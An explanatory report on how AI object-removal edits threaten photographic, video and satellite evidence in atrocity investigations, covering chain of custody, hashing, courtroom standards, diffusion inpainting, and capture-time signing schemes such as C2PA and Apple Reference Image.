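# AI Removal Edits and the Integrity of Evidence in Conflict and Human Rights Work

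## How images of atrocities become evidence

A removal edit takes something out of a photograph, video or satellite image and fills the gap with plausible background. Retouchers made such edits by hand long before computers. With artificial intelligence (AI) programs, anyone who can circle an object or type a sentence can now make them in seconds, and can remove a rifle, a soldier or a freshly dug grave as easily as a stranger in a holiday photo.

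Human rights investigators often cannot reach the scene of a crime, so they work from what other people filmed and posted, and from satellite images. Using publicly available material like this to establish facts is called open-source investigation. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) sets out international standards for it. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) worked on the manual with a research centre at Berkeley's law school and issued the final edition in 2022. The harm a removal edit does to an investigation depends a good deal on when somebody makes it, so this section follows an image from the camera to the courtroom.

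### A video from Benghazi

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli. According to *Open Source Evidence and the International Criminal Court*, the warrant drew heavily on social media. It accused him of committing or ordering the murder of 33 people in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017. One of the videos shows him holding a weapon in his left hand and shooting three figures in the head.

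Some of the videos came from Al-Werfalli's own comrades in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, The Irish Times reported in *Social media evidence a game-changer in war crimes trial*, and the judges traced the evidence for one incident to the brigade's media centre. Anyone who filmed these videos or handled them early on could have edited a man out before the public saw them. A passer-by's video starts with someone friendlier to investigators, but it too may pass through a relative, an activist and two or three chat groups before it appears in public.

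When someone uploads a video, Facebook and its competitors usually convert it into a new file that plays well on phones, and information about the original recording is often lost. Other users download the result, trim it, add captions and post it again. An investigator may later find forty versions. OHCHR advises investigators to speak of the "first copy found online", since an earlier post may have disappeared and searches cannot reach private messages.

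The investigator then collects the file. For material that may go to court, the Protocol's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. Good practice adds the video file, the surrounding comments, the collector's name, the time of collection, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. An archive keeps one evidentiary copy unaltered and makes working copies for analysis, with a record of everyone who handles them. Years later, a prosecutor may select ninety seconds of the video, an expert may enlarge and label them, and the defence can respond. Someone could make a removal edit at any of these stages, but later edits can be checked against earlier copies.

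Al-Werfalli died before any trial, so no judge tested the videos in full. As of *Evidence of Atrocity Crimes* (2024), his was still the only ICC warrant based predominantly on open-source evidence. Galpin wrote in *The Social Media Battlefield* (2025) that the court had yet to rule on whether user-generated evidence collected from social media is admissible. National courts have gone further. The international law blog Opinio Juris described one case in *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017), in which a Swedish court convicted a Syrian man of war crimes, partly on the basis of Facebook posts, and sentenced him to life in prison. The court apparently used the posts to build a timeline showing that there had been no time for a trial before a prisoner was executed.

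### A satellite image of Timbuktu

Two satellite images show the Sidi Al Bekkai mausoleum standing on 22 December 2012 and gone on 25 December. UNOSAT, the United Nations' satellite analysis centre, prepared the comparison for the ICC's case against Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi over the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu. *Earth observation technology's alignment with OHCHR indicators*, by Rapach, Riccardi and Wheate, reproduces it with a white arrow marking the spot.

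Relatively few people handle a satellite image before it becomes evidence, and most of them are professionals. A commercial satellite records the scene and sends the data to a ground station. The operator corrects the geometry and colour, files the image under its time and coordinates, and sells a copy. An analyst compares images from different dates, marks the relevant feature with an arrow, and writes a report for the parties and the judges. The operator normally keeps its own copy, so an analyst who erased a building from the purchased one would run a considerable risk of being caught.

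The protection weakens when the picture reaches investigators another way, such as in a screenshot or a government handout. Rapach and colleagues write that, in the case over the shooting down of flight MH17, Russia tried to introduce fake images of a military site, which news organisations quickly exposed.

Courts accept before-and-after comparisons of satellite and aerial images, which have a long record in atrocity cases. Spy-plane photographs, for example, helped locate mass graves for the Yugoslavia tribunal. Rapach and colleagues found no case in which anyone had challenged the comparison method itself, and they suggest that judges accept it because it takes no technical training to follow. But the method assumes that both images are genuine. If a mass grave appears between March and April and someone erases it from the April image, the two images will match, and an analyst who compares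 them correctly will report no change. *Evidence of Atrocity Crimes* cites an April 2022 New York Times investigation that used satellite images to show, contrary to Russian claims, that bodies had lain in Bucha, Ukraine, for weeks. If someone had removed the bodies from the earlier images before the reporters obtained them, the same comparison would have supported the Russian claims.

### Copies, metadata and the hash

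With film, the original was a physical object, and every print was a little worse. A digital original is the file that the device first wrote, and an exact copy is just as good because every bit is the same. The file that a platform sends back after an upload is usually a new one that shows the same scene but contains different data.

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the time, place and device. It can be very useful for checking an account of events, but it is easy to change. Free software can move a photograph's date by a year without altering the image. After a platform converts a video, any metadata describes the new file instead of the original. Missing metadata is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and OHCHR tells investigators to verify such items in other ways.

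The hash gives a firmer check, within limits. A photograph of a single grey pixel can be stored as one number, such as 97, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns that file into a 64-character code that begins ca978112. Brightening the pixel to 98, a change nobody could see, produces a completely different code that begins 3e23e816. The same thing happens if one pixel changes among the twelve million in a phone photograph. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file that produces a code chosen in advance, so files with the same code are identical.

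In a hypothetical case, a soldier films a killing on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague edits the video to remove the officer standing at the left of the frame. The brigade posts the video on Wednesday, and on Thursday an archive downloads it and computes the file's hash. Three years later, an expert computes the hash again in front of the judges and gets the same 64 characters. The match proves that the file has not changed since Thursday. It does not show whether the video was edited before then, so a court would be wrong to treat it as proof that the recording is unaltered.

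Two authentic copies of one video, downloaded from different platforms, will almost always have different hashes because each platform converts the file in its own way, so a mismatch alone does not show tampering. An archivist who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it, so the original hash must be stored where the archivist cannot change it.

### Authentic, admissible, persuasive

Archivists and lawyers mean different things by "authentic". To an archivist, an item is authentic if it has stayed unchanged since collection or if all changes to it are on record. By that standard, the brigade's doctored video is authentic. In law, authentication means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is, so the outcome depends on what that party claims. A prosecutor can succeed if she offers the video as "what the brigade posted on Wednesday", even though someone edited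 it on Tuesday, but she should fail if she offers it as a true record of who stood in the yard.

Admissibility is whether the judges let an item into the record. International criminal tribunals generally consider its relevance, its probative value (whether it helps prove or disprove a fact at issue), and whether that value justifies any prejudice to a fair trial. Even a genuine image can be ruled inadmissible. In the ICC case against Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, the court did not accept satellite images without annotations, which Rapach and colleagues use to illustrate the relevance requirement.

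Weight is how far judges rely on an item after admitting it, given the other evidence. OHCHR notes that international criminal courts generally have a lower bar for admission than some national systems, but judges everywhere consider how investigators collected an item when deciding its weight. A suspicion of editing may therefore well not keep an image out of an international trial. It is more likely to be raised in arguments about weight, where corroboration matters a lot and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Commissions of inquiry, which establish facts without convicting anyone, usually apply the lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe".

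### Removal, addition and deletion

When someone adds an object to an image, investigators can test whether it was really there. If the object is a tank, they can check its model, the direction of its shadow, and whether it appears in other footage of the same road at the same time. If someone removes a tank instead, nothing in the image gives investigators a reason to ask whether one was there, or to look for other footage that might show it.

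The legal effect of a removal edit also depends on what it removes. Lawyers distinguish evidence that a crime took place from "linkage" evidence, which connects the crime to a particular person who may not have physically carried it out. Erasing a body from a video weakens the evidence of the crime itself, while erasing a commander who stood watching removes the link to him but leaves the video looking as damning as before.

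Some psychological evidence suggests that people miss deletions more readily than additions. *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) reviews an experiment in which people saw line drawings of objects such as cars and later judged versions with a feature added or removed. They spotted additions fairly well but did no better than chance on deletions, even after seeing the original drawing six times. Maki's own subjects read descriptions of everyday activities, spent ten minutes on another task, and then picked out which sentences had changed. They wrongly called a sentence "same" 39% of the time when it had lost a detail and 15% when it had gained one. A week later the figures were 66% and 28%. Added details were easier to notice if they were odd, but oddness made no difference for deleted details.

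The pattern is not universal. Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, describe mixed results from earlier studies. Deletions were easier to identify when part of an object changed, and additions were easier when a whole object changed. In all of these experiments, people had seen an earlier version of the scene, which a judge looking at a single exhibit has not.

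Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed people one photograph at a time, which is closer to the judge's position. Their 707 online volunteers sorted real from altered photographs correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a second experiment with new pictures gave 62%. In the first experiment, people did worse on physically plausible changes, including added or removed objects, than on impossible shadows and bent buildings. The results combined additions and removals, so they don't show which are harder to spot. In a newer eye-tracking experiment with 59 people, Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used AI to replace objects in photographs, such as a dog with a cat or a toaster. People often looked straight at the edited spot and still judged the picture unaltered, especially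 when the new object fitted the scene. Deng did not test removals, but a patch of ordinary floor where the dog had been would presumably fit at least as well as the cat.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that AI models that answer questions about pictures often report a removed part as still visible. It also tested three object-detection programs on 452 pairs of original and edited images, and none gave a usable sign that the part was missing.

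Deleting a file is different from editing something out of it. Platforms delete a lot of war footage under their own rules, and OHCHR warns that graphic posts, which may be the best proof of a crime, are among the most likely to be deleted. That loss is serious, but it tends to leave signs that someone can notice, such as a dead link, a gap in a numbered series, or a witness who remembers posting the video. The deleted file may also remain on the disk until something overwrites it. A removal edit leaves a file that opens normally but no longer contains the pixels that the new background replaced. Someone can also combine the two by posting the edited version and deleting the original, so that the "first copy found online" is the false one.

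### Where people would put the effort

Some engineers and camera makers favour signing at capture, in which the device attaches a cryptographic signature when it takes the picture, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the best-known open standard for such signed records. Many archivists and investigators prefer to protect the copies they hold and compare them with copies held elsewhere, since editing one copy doesn't change the others. Lawyers disagree about whether judges can handle altered images under the existing rules of evidence or need new ones. Others consider false denials the bigger danger, because now that everyone knows images can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine video as fake. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024)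 predicts that courts will struggle with growing doubt about whether content is authentic, as ICC prosecutors rely more on such material. Anyone campaigning for signatures or new rules has to publicize removal edits, and that publicity makes false denials easier to believe.

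## How AI removes an object from an image

When a soldier stands in front of a wall, the camera does not record the part of the wall he blocks. A program that removes him from the image has to fill in that part, and inpainting methods differ mainly in where they get the replacement.

Older methods filled the gap left by a removed object using the rest of the same picture. A retoucher copied a clean stretch of wall over a man, and early algorithms such as Telea's spread the colours at the edge of the gap inward. Either method can hide a small object on sand or sky. On a large gap, copying tends to leave repeated details, such as the same crack twice, and spreading leaves a blur. Neural networks trained on photographs did better. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lists one of these, LaMa, between the classical algorithms and the diffusion models that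 are now common.

A diffusion model generates the fill from patterns learned from a very large number of pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion and tested it on filling gaps in images. People who were shown a real photograph beside one that the model had partly filled in preferred the filled one 21% of the time, compared with 13.6% for another model, LaMa. If people could not tell the filled images from real ones, the figure would be about 50%.

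### From mask to finished picture

The process starts with a mask, a grid the size of the photograph with a 1 for every pixel to replace and a 0 for every pixel to keep. A person can paint it by hand, or software can outline an object that the person has clicked on or named. Masks are often small: in the 30,000 edits that Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, put together, the median mask covered about 4% of the picture. They write the whole process in one line:

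x̃ = D(ReverseDiffusion(E(x), M))

Here x is the original photograph, M is the mask, E is the encoder, D is the decoder and x̃ is the output image. ReverseDiffusion is the middle stage, which fills the gap.

The encoder is a neural network that compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, it shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per cell, so a 512 × 512 colour photograph goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The latent keeps the layout and the objects but can hold little fine detail. Rombach and colleagues compressed the pictures because running a diffusion model on full-size pixels took too much computing. They warned that the loss could matter in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

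The diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled with random noise. In training it receives a noisy latent and estimates the noise, and the training program adjusts it to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the noise actually added. A model that can do this can also start from pure noise and work towards a clean picture in steps. For a removal, it receives the mask and the latent of the original photograph at every step as well. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FlashClear*, give the formula for one step, which in slightly simpler notation is:

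ε̂ = G(zₜ, M, r, t, c)

zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

G is the network, and ε̂ is its estimate of the noise in zₜ, the noisy latent at step t. r is the latent of the original photograph, and c is any further guidance, such as a text description. aₜ follows a fixed schedule, rising from near 0, when the latent is almost all noise, to near 1, when it is almost clean.

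In the second line, the expression in brackets divided by √aₜ is the current estimate of the clean latent. The rest of the line mixes that estimate with less noise than before. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.1, aₜ is 0.25 and the network estimates the noise as 0.9. The estimate of the clean value is then about 0.64. If the next value on the schedule is 0.81, the number becomes about 0.97, and the process repeats.

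Diffusion models in 2021 took 25 to 1,000 denoising steps. FlashClear, whose developers include staff of the phone maker Honor, removes an object in four steps, and *OSOR* (2026) describes a model that needs only one.

Many programs also reset the area outside the mask to the original latent, with a matching amount of noise, after every step. *ReState* (2026) describes a recent example. This reset holds the surroundings in place, but the decoder then redraws the entire picture from the latent, including the area outside the mask. The differences are subtle, and most of the camera's sensor noise is lost. When Nebioglu and colleagues ran photographs through the encoder and decoder without removing anything, they reproduced 97% of the change in the background's fine detail seen after a removal.

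The last step is optional. The program can cut out the new pixels inside the mask and paste them into the original photograph:

final picture = M · x̃ + (1 − M) · x

This restores the original pixel exactly wherever M is 0. Photoshop's Generative Fill and several open-source tools already offer it, mostly because it gives a better picture. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, call the pasted version "spliced" and the unpasted one "fully regenerated". Pasting didn't work well with Stable Diffusion XL, one of the models they used, because the model discoloured the whole picture and a patch from its output stood out badly in the original. They therefore left its spliced version out of their dataset.

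Newer models such as FLUX.1 use a different kind of network and a related training method called flow matching, but they still encode, generate and decode. Mareen and colleagues used three FLUX.1 models, only one of which was specially trained to fill gaps. The other two produced better fills on average, so a good removal no longer seems to require a specialised model.

### Editors that redraw everything

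With a chat-based editor, the user uploads a photograph and types a request such as "remove the sign", usually without a mask. The model then generates a whole new picture that resembles the old one everywhere except where the sign was. Pandolfini and colleagues write that chat interfaces often regenerate the whole image by default, and they list unwanted side effects including changed identities, altered lighting and visible graininess.

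*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a picture changes outside the area where the edit belongs, using 1,053 editing requests to the open model Qwen-Image-Edit. At 512 × 512 pixels, the match was 12.1 decibels on a standard scale where higher is closer, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the range from black to white. On a sample of 160 requests at 1024 × 1024, which suits the model better, the match was 22.3 decibels, or an error of about 8% of the range. These numbers overstate what a viewer would notice, because a slight shift in framing can produce a large error in a picture that looks much the same. When the researchers fed the output back in for further rounds, errors built up and the match fell to 9.9 decibels.

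Pasting the result back through a mask fixed nearly all of this, though software-drawn masks caused other problems. A simple masked edit altered faces or lettering next to the mask 48% of the time. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 2% by checking each result against the original and shrinking the mask when the check failed.

Such side effects matter a good deal for evidence, because someone who asks a chat-based editor to remove one officer from a photograph may also unintentionally change the face of the man beside him, a unit badge or a number plate. *Domain-Grounded Candidate Selection for Agentic Image Editing* (2026) reports that a commercial editor, asked only to remove shadows, sometimes rebuilt parts of the scene or added new objects.

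The two kinds of edit also look different when compared with an intact copy. If the officer was removed with a masked edit and the original pixels were pasted back, subtracting one picture from the other leaves a single patch roughly where he stood. A whole-image edit leaves differences everywhere, so a person has to look for the missing man. Without an intact copy, an examiner has only the traces of the editing. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-image editors largely wipe out the local seams that forensic software looks for and leave a faint trace of the editor over the entire picture.

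### Shadows, reflections and other traces

A man in a sunlit yard casts a shadow, and he may also be reflected in a window or a puddle. If the mask covers only the man, a program that changes only the masked area will leave the shadow and any reflection in the image. According to *GeoRemover* (2025), models trained to stick closely to the mask leave such effects behind, while models with more freedom sometimes erase neighbouring objects too.

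Developers have mostly addressed the problem through training, using pairs of pictures of the same scene with and without an object so that the model can learn which changes go together. FlashClear's generator receives a mask of the object alone. During training, a second network evaluates the generator's output with a wider mask that includes the shadow and reflection, so the generator learns to clear those areas even though the user hasn't marked them.

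Results are still uneven. In *PICABench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (October 2025) tested 11 image editors on 900 requests, including removals, and checked whether light, materials and nearby objects behaved as physics requires. They concluded that physical realism remained a hard problem, though editors have advanced since then.

The fill can also fail. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) addresses two known faults: the model puts a new object into the gap instead of background, and the patch differs slightly in colour from its surroundings. Plain backgrounds such as sand, water or a blank wall are presumably easier to fill correctly than a crowd, so freshly turned earth in an open field would be among the easier things to remove.

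### Video

When an object is removed from a video, the fill also has to stay consistent from one frame to the next. If a program fills each frame separately, the new patch of wall looks slightly different every time and flickers. But a video, unlike a single photograph, can show the wall behind the man in other frames, as he walks or the camera turns. Programs such as ProPainter, from 2023, track the motion and carry those pixels into the gap, so part of the fill may be a true record of the wall.

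More recent programs use diffusion models that process all the frames of a short clip together, which is slow. Dong, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *StreamErase* that one such program, ROSE, took two minutes to process a five-second clip. Their own system processes the frames in order and needs only one denoising step. It keeps the opening frames and the latest ones in memory, which stops the picture from drifting. It removes objects at 26 frames per second with a delay of under a second, and quality stayed stable when clip length increased from 5 to 30 seconds.

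StreamErase ran on a single H200, an expensive data-centre chip, at 832 × 480 pixels, about a fifth as many as in full high definition. It is still fast enough for someone to edit a live broadcast as it goes out, and the public might then never have an unedited version to compare.

*BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) tests how completely AI methods remove an object from a video. It uses 180 pairs of videos, each showing a scene with and without an object. Half the pairs are real scenes filmed from a tripod before and after the object was taken away, and the rest were made with a video generator. An AI model graded the output of ten removal methods, judging separately whether the object was gone and whether its effects on the scene were gone too. The AI grades agreed with human grades almost as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

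Eight of the ten methods removed an object's effects on the scene less well than the object itself. The six best methods had the most trouble with steam, followed by physical traces such as ripples, dust trails and footprints. They removed shadows and reflections somewhat better but often left them behind. EffectErase (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on 60,000 pairs of videos, scored highest on both the object and its effects. Its lead suggests that more and better paired footage would improve removal and make these leftovers rarer.

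An object's effects on the movement of people and things around it may be harder to remove. *DualEraser* (2026) reports a failure of its own method in which a child disappears from a video but the basketball keeps moving as if the child were still playing with it. Similarly, removing a person from checkpoint footage might leave a crowd parting around the empty space.

### Satellite images

An edit to a satellite image has to be consistent with the measurements of the ground that the image contains, although the task may look easier because the camera points almost straight down and there is only one frame. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, met several of the difficulties at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States while building a set of 30 altered and 30 authentic satellite images for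 testing forensic software. They altered 20 of the images by pasting in a piece of another image, and used a diffusion model to generate the new content in the other ten. Most of the edits added things such as aeroplanes and buildings, but the model also generated barren land and green space, which is much closer to what a removal would need.

The first difficulty was the size of the scenes, some of which measured 4096 × 4096 pixels. The diffusion model gave poor results unless the mask covered between 15% and 30% of the picture, but at half a metre per pixel, a building 20 metres square takes up 1,600 pixels, or about 0.01% of a scene that size. The team therefore had the model work on a small section around each mask and then fitted the result back into the full image. People still had to choose each location by hand, which the team described as an obstacle to making such images in large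 numbers, though it would not much hinder someone who wanted only a few convincing fakes.

The model also tended to stretch an object until it filled the mask. A pixel in these images covers between 0.31 and 1 metre of ground, so an analyst can measure anything in them, and a car ten metres long is obviously wrong. Arndt and colleagues prevented the stretching by matching the mask to the object's real size in metres. A removal leaves no object to measure, but the ground that replaces it still has to match its surroundings, with furrows spaced as they are in the rest of the field and roads keeping their width.

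Many satellite images are also georeferenced, which means the file ties each pixel to a place on the Earth. Arndt and colleagues saved theirs as GeoTIFFs, a common format for this. Georeferencing lets analysts line images up for before-and-after comparisons, so for the removal of a house from one image of a village to go unnoticed, the house has to be missing from every other image of the same date range. Whole-image editors are poorly suited to such files. If one shifted the scene by four pixels at half a metre per pixel, every building in the village would appear two metres out of place.

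Many satellites record more than the three visible colours. The most familiar extra band is near-infrared, which healthy plants reflect strongly and most roofs and roads do not. Arndt and colleagues worked with three-colour images because the ready-made diffusion models accept only three channels. If someone used such a model to paint grass over a building, the visible colours would change but the other bands would not. The near-infrared image would still show a dark rectangle where the grass should be bright.

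Arndt and colleagues did not test how reliably such a mismatch would show up. The reliability would depend on the materials, since bare soil painted over a dusty roof might differ very little from it. The check also requires the full set of bands. The satellite's operator normally has them, but an investigator working from a screenshot or a press handout has only the three colours that the editor changed.

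## The case for signing images when they are taken

Leftover shadows, flicker and an untouched near-infrared band can reveal an edit, but they are all mistakes, and better editing programs make fewer of them. People who favour signing at capture want a check that doesn't depend on such mistakes. If the camera signs a photograph when it takes it, an investigator can later check whether the file still matches what the camera signed, without having to judge whether a patch of wall looks wrong. The check works as well on a perfect edit as on a clumsy one.

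Signing a video when it is filmed also covers the period that worries investigators most, the time before an archive collects it. The signature would expose an edit made during that time, which the archive's hash cannot reveal.

Human rights workers had this idea well before today's AI editors existed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, began building capture tools with the Guardian Project's software developers about fifteen years ago. People were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false, and the two groups wanted an "eyewitness mode" on every camera. They proposed it to large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but Gregory writes that "we were too early". Industry support has since grown. C2PA counted more than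 500 members and 6,000 affiliates in July 2026, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* recommends its standard.

### How a camera signs a photograph

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the device, which uses it to compute a signature from a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the data, but cannot use that key to make a new signature.

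C2PA (2026) uses a photograph as its main example in version 2.3 of its technical specification. The camera computes a hash of the picture and writes a set of statements, called assertions, which can include details of the camera, the location, a thumbnail and the hash. It then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, or Content Credential, which the camera stores inside the image file. The hash of the picture leaves out the bytes that hold the manifest, because their content is not final until the camera has signed the claim.

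In short:

h = H(picture)

a = H(assertion containing h)

s = Sign(private key, claim containing a)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing the picture changes h, which changes a, which changes the claim, so s no longer matches it. An editor would need the camera's private key to make a new s.

A signature is of little use unless the verifier knows whose key made it. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which an authority states who holds the key. A higher authority may have certified that authority, and the checking program follows the chain until it reaches one it already trusts. C2PA publishes a list of such authorities as part of a conformance programme, which also has a separate list for timestamp services (C2PA, 2025).

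The specification defines three levels for a manifest. A Well-Formed manifest follows the format's rules. It is also Valid if the signature matches, the certificate was within its lifetime at signing, and the issuer has not revoked it. It is Trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the program's list. A manifest signed with a home-made certificate could presumably be Valid but not Trusted. C2PA also recommends that programs let users add their own authorities, so a court and a newsroom might grade the same file differently.

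The time needs separate proof, because anyone can set a camera's clock wrong. Where possible, the camera or app sends a hash of its finished signature to an independent timestamp service, which returns a signed date and time proving that the signature existed by then. Atrocity cases often reach court many years after the events, and a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. A timestamp lets a court in 2036 establish that a camera signed the picture in 2026, while its certificate was still valid. A photographer without a connection can add the timestamp later, but it will show the later date.

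When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one containing hashes of both the edited picture and the camera's manifest, so nobody can change the earlier record undetected. C2PA's guidance for developers requires every standard manifest to state whether the program created the file or opened an existing one for editing.

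### Removing an officer from a signed photograph

Suppose a journalist photographs a checkpoint at 10:15 with a signing camera, while an officer stands beside the barrier. The picture's hash begins with 7f3a, and a timestamp service confirms the signature at 10:16. That evening someone edits the officer out of the picture and fills the gap with road.

If the editor used a program that supports C2PA and left recording on, the file passes the check. The newest manifest identifies the editing program, records that it opened and changed an existing picture, and marks the change as made by AI. The camera's manifest follows, and its thumbnail still shows the officer beside the barrier. The verifier cannot recheck the camera's hash, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing program checks the hash when it opens the photograph and records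 the result. The description of the edit may be vague, so a verifier who ignores the thumbnail might learn only that AI changed something. The standard also lets an editor remove some earlier assertions, for example to protect a witness, but the new claim must list the ones removed.

Someone who wants to hide an edit might use a program that ignores C2PA and leave the camera's manifest in place. The picture's hash now begins with c41e, while the manifest still contains the original hash, which begins with 7f3a. Because the two differ, the verifier returns the error assertion.dataHash.mismatch, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests* explains.

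If the editor tries to repair the damage by writing c41e into the assertion, the assertion's own hash changes and no longer matches the hash in the claim, so the verifier sees assertion.hashedURI.mismatch instead. Correcting the claim breaks the signature. The editor can sign the corrected claim, but only with their own key, which can't be traced to any authority on the list. The resulting record is at best Valid but not Trusted, which might still fool a verifier who checks only whether the signature fits.

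A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not where or how much. Brightening the sky would produce the same error as removing the officer. The verifier needs the original or a forensic examination to find out what happened at the barrier.

The editor's easiest option is to delete the manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security considerations that its design does not protect against complete removal. Once the manifest is gone, a verifier finds no record, as with most photographs. C2PA's explainer gives an answer beginning with "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

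C2PA's partial remedy is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a set of features computed from the picture, which near-copies share. A removal edit often changes only a few per cent of a picture, so the edited photograph might still match the original's fingerprint. If somebody had stored the camera's manifest in a searchable online collection, the match could lead the verifier to the manifest and its thumbnail, which shows the officer. But a fingerprint match cannot show that the file is unaltered, and the specification forbids using it for that purpose.

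The editor might also delete the manifest and then open the doctored picture in a program that supports C2PA, and the program would sign it. The new record would begin with that program and contain no camera entry. C2PA's explainer discusses a milder case, in which someone crops a picture without recording the crop and later opens the picture in a supporting program. Whoever signs the new record implicitly vouches for the crop as well. By the same reasoning, a news agency that signed the doctored checkpoint photograph would be vouching for a removal it might not know about.

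An edited picture cannot pass as the one the camera signed unless the editor obtains a trusted key. According to C2PA's explainer, the match fails after "any alteration to either the asset or the provenance, however insignificant". If the journalist keeps the original and both versions are later presented in court, the judges can see which one the camera signed, even if no expert can find a flaw in the other. This is a substantial advantage over looking for seams and leftover shadows, but it depends on somebody having signed the original and kept it.

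### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signed data has not changed since the holder of a particular private key signed it. If the certificate is trusted, the verifier also knows that a recognised authority certified the signer. A trusted timestamp shows that the signing happened no later than a given time.

Investigators still need to be careful with the time and place recorded in a signed photograph. The specification distinguishes assertions the signer makes from those it only passes on, such as text typed by a user. The hash may cover a GPS position in the photograph's ordinary metadata, which makes any later change detectable, but the signer vouches for the position's accuracy only if it puts the position in an assertion of its own. A prosecutor who relies on a signed photograph to show that soldiers were in a certain village should check which kind of location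 data it contains.

The advocates do not promise that a signed picture is true, and C2PA's explainer says that provenance alone cannot establish this. Camera Verify, a service in Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, issues reports on how a photograph was made, but Sony warns customers that the service does not check whether the photograph shows what people claim it shows. The officer may have been an actor, or the caption may name the wrong town. The signature would also be valid if the officer had stepped out of the frame before the journalist took the picture.

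A signature also cannot reveal changes made before the signing. A person could remove the officer on a computer, display the result on a good screen and photograph the screen with a signing camera. The new photograph would have a valid signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem soon after Apple published a signing system for the iPhone. Sony's cameras record extra information so that the company can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. To rule out this trick, a court would need the result of Sony's check as well as the signature.

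### Moving the signature closer to the lens

Even when the scene in front of the lens is real, the device signs the picture some time after capturing it. A modern phone heavily processes the sensor's output to make it presentable, and most systems sign the processed picture. Apple (2026) argues that an attacker could feed false pixels into the connection between sensor and processor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the phone signs it. Removing a person from a picture takes seconds, so a compromised phone could in principle do it before signing.

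Apple's alternative, Apple Reference Image, first appeared in the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. When the photographer turns the mode on, the sensor itself signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Apple's servers then develop this raw data, a "secure digital negative," into a viewable picture and sign it. Apple says that nobody, including its own staff, can see the photograph during the process, and that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. If a fraudulent image gets through, Apple can revoke it without exposing the photographer.

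Apple also records an earliest and a latest possible time for each photograph. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the most recent one. After taking a photograph, it requests another, and both go into the record. If the two tokens for the checkpoint picture read 10:05 and 10:16, the phone took it between those times. The standard C2PA timestamp would give only the later limit, so the picture could be a week old. But photographers in war zones often lose their connection, and someone who had been offline for two days would presumably get limits at least two days apart.

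If the system works as Apple describes, it gives a stronger guarantee than signing a processed picture. But it has been in public use for less than three months, and most of what is known about its security comes from Apple. Every picture also depends on Apple's servers, and some of the developers in InfoQ's report objected that the promise of anonymity does too. C2PA spreads trust across many manufacturers and certificate authorities, which avoids reliance on a single company but gives an attacker more keys to target.

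### Apps built for evidence

Few people who witness a crime have a new iPhone or a professional camera with them. Human rights groups and some companies have therefore developed controlled-capture apps, which use software to secure images on ordinary phones. The app takes the picture itself instead of accepting one from the phone's gallery, so the user has no chance to edit the picture before the app secures it.

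eyeWitness to Atrocities, an organisation that the International Bar Association founded, offers one such app free of charge. It records the time, the place and other metadata with each photograph or video, computes a hash and keeps the file encrypted. The user then sends the file to eyeWitness, which stores the original and documents what happens to it. A court that doubts the file can turn to an organisation as well as a cryptographic record. TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019) gives the intended users as human rights defenders, journalists and ordinary citizens. TRIAL International, which helps victims of mass crimes bring cases, has used the app in its own work.

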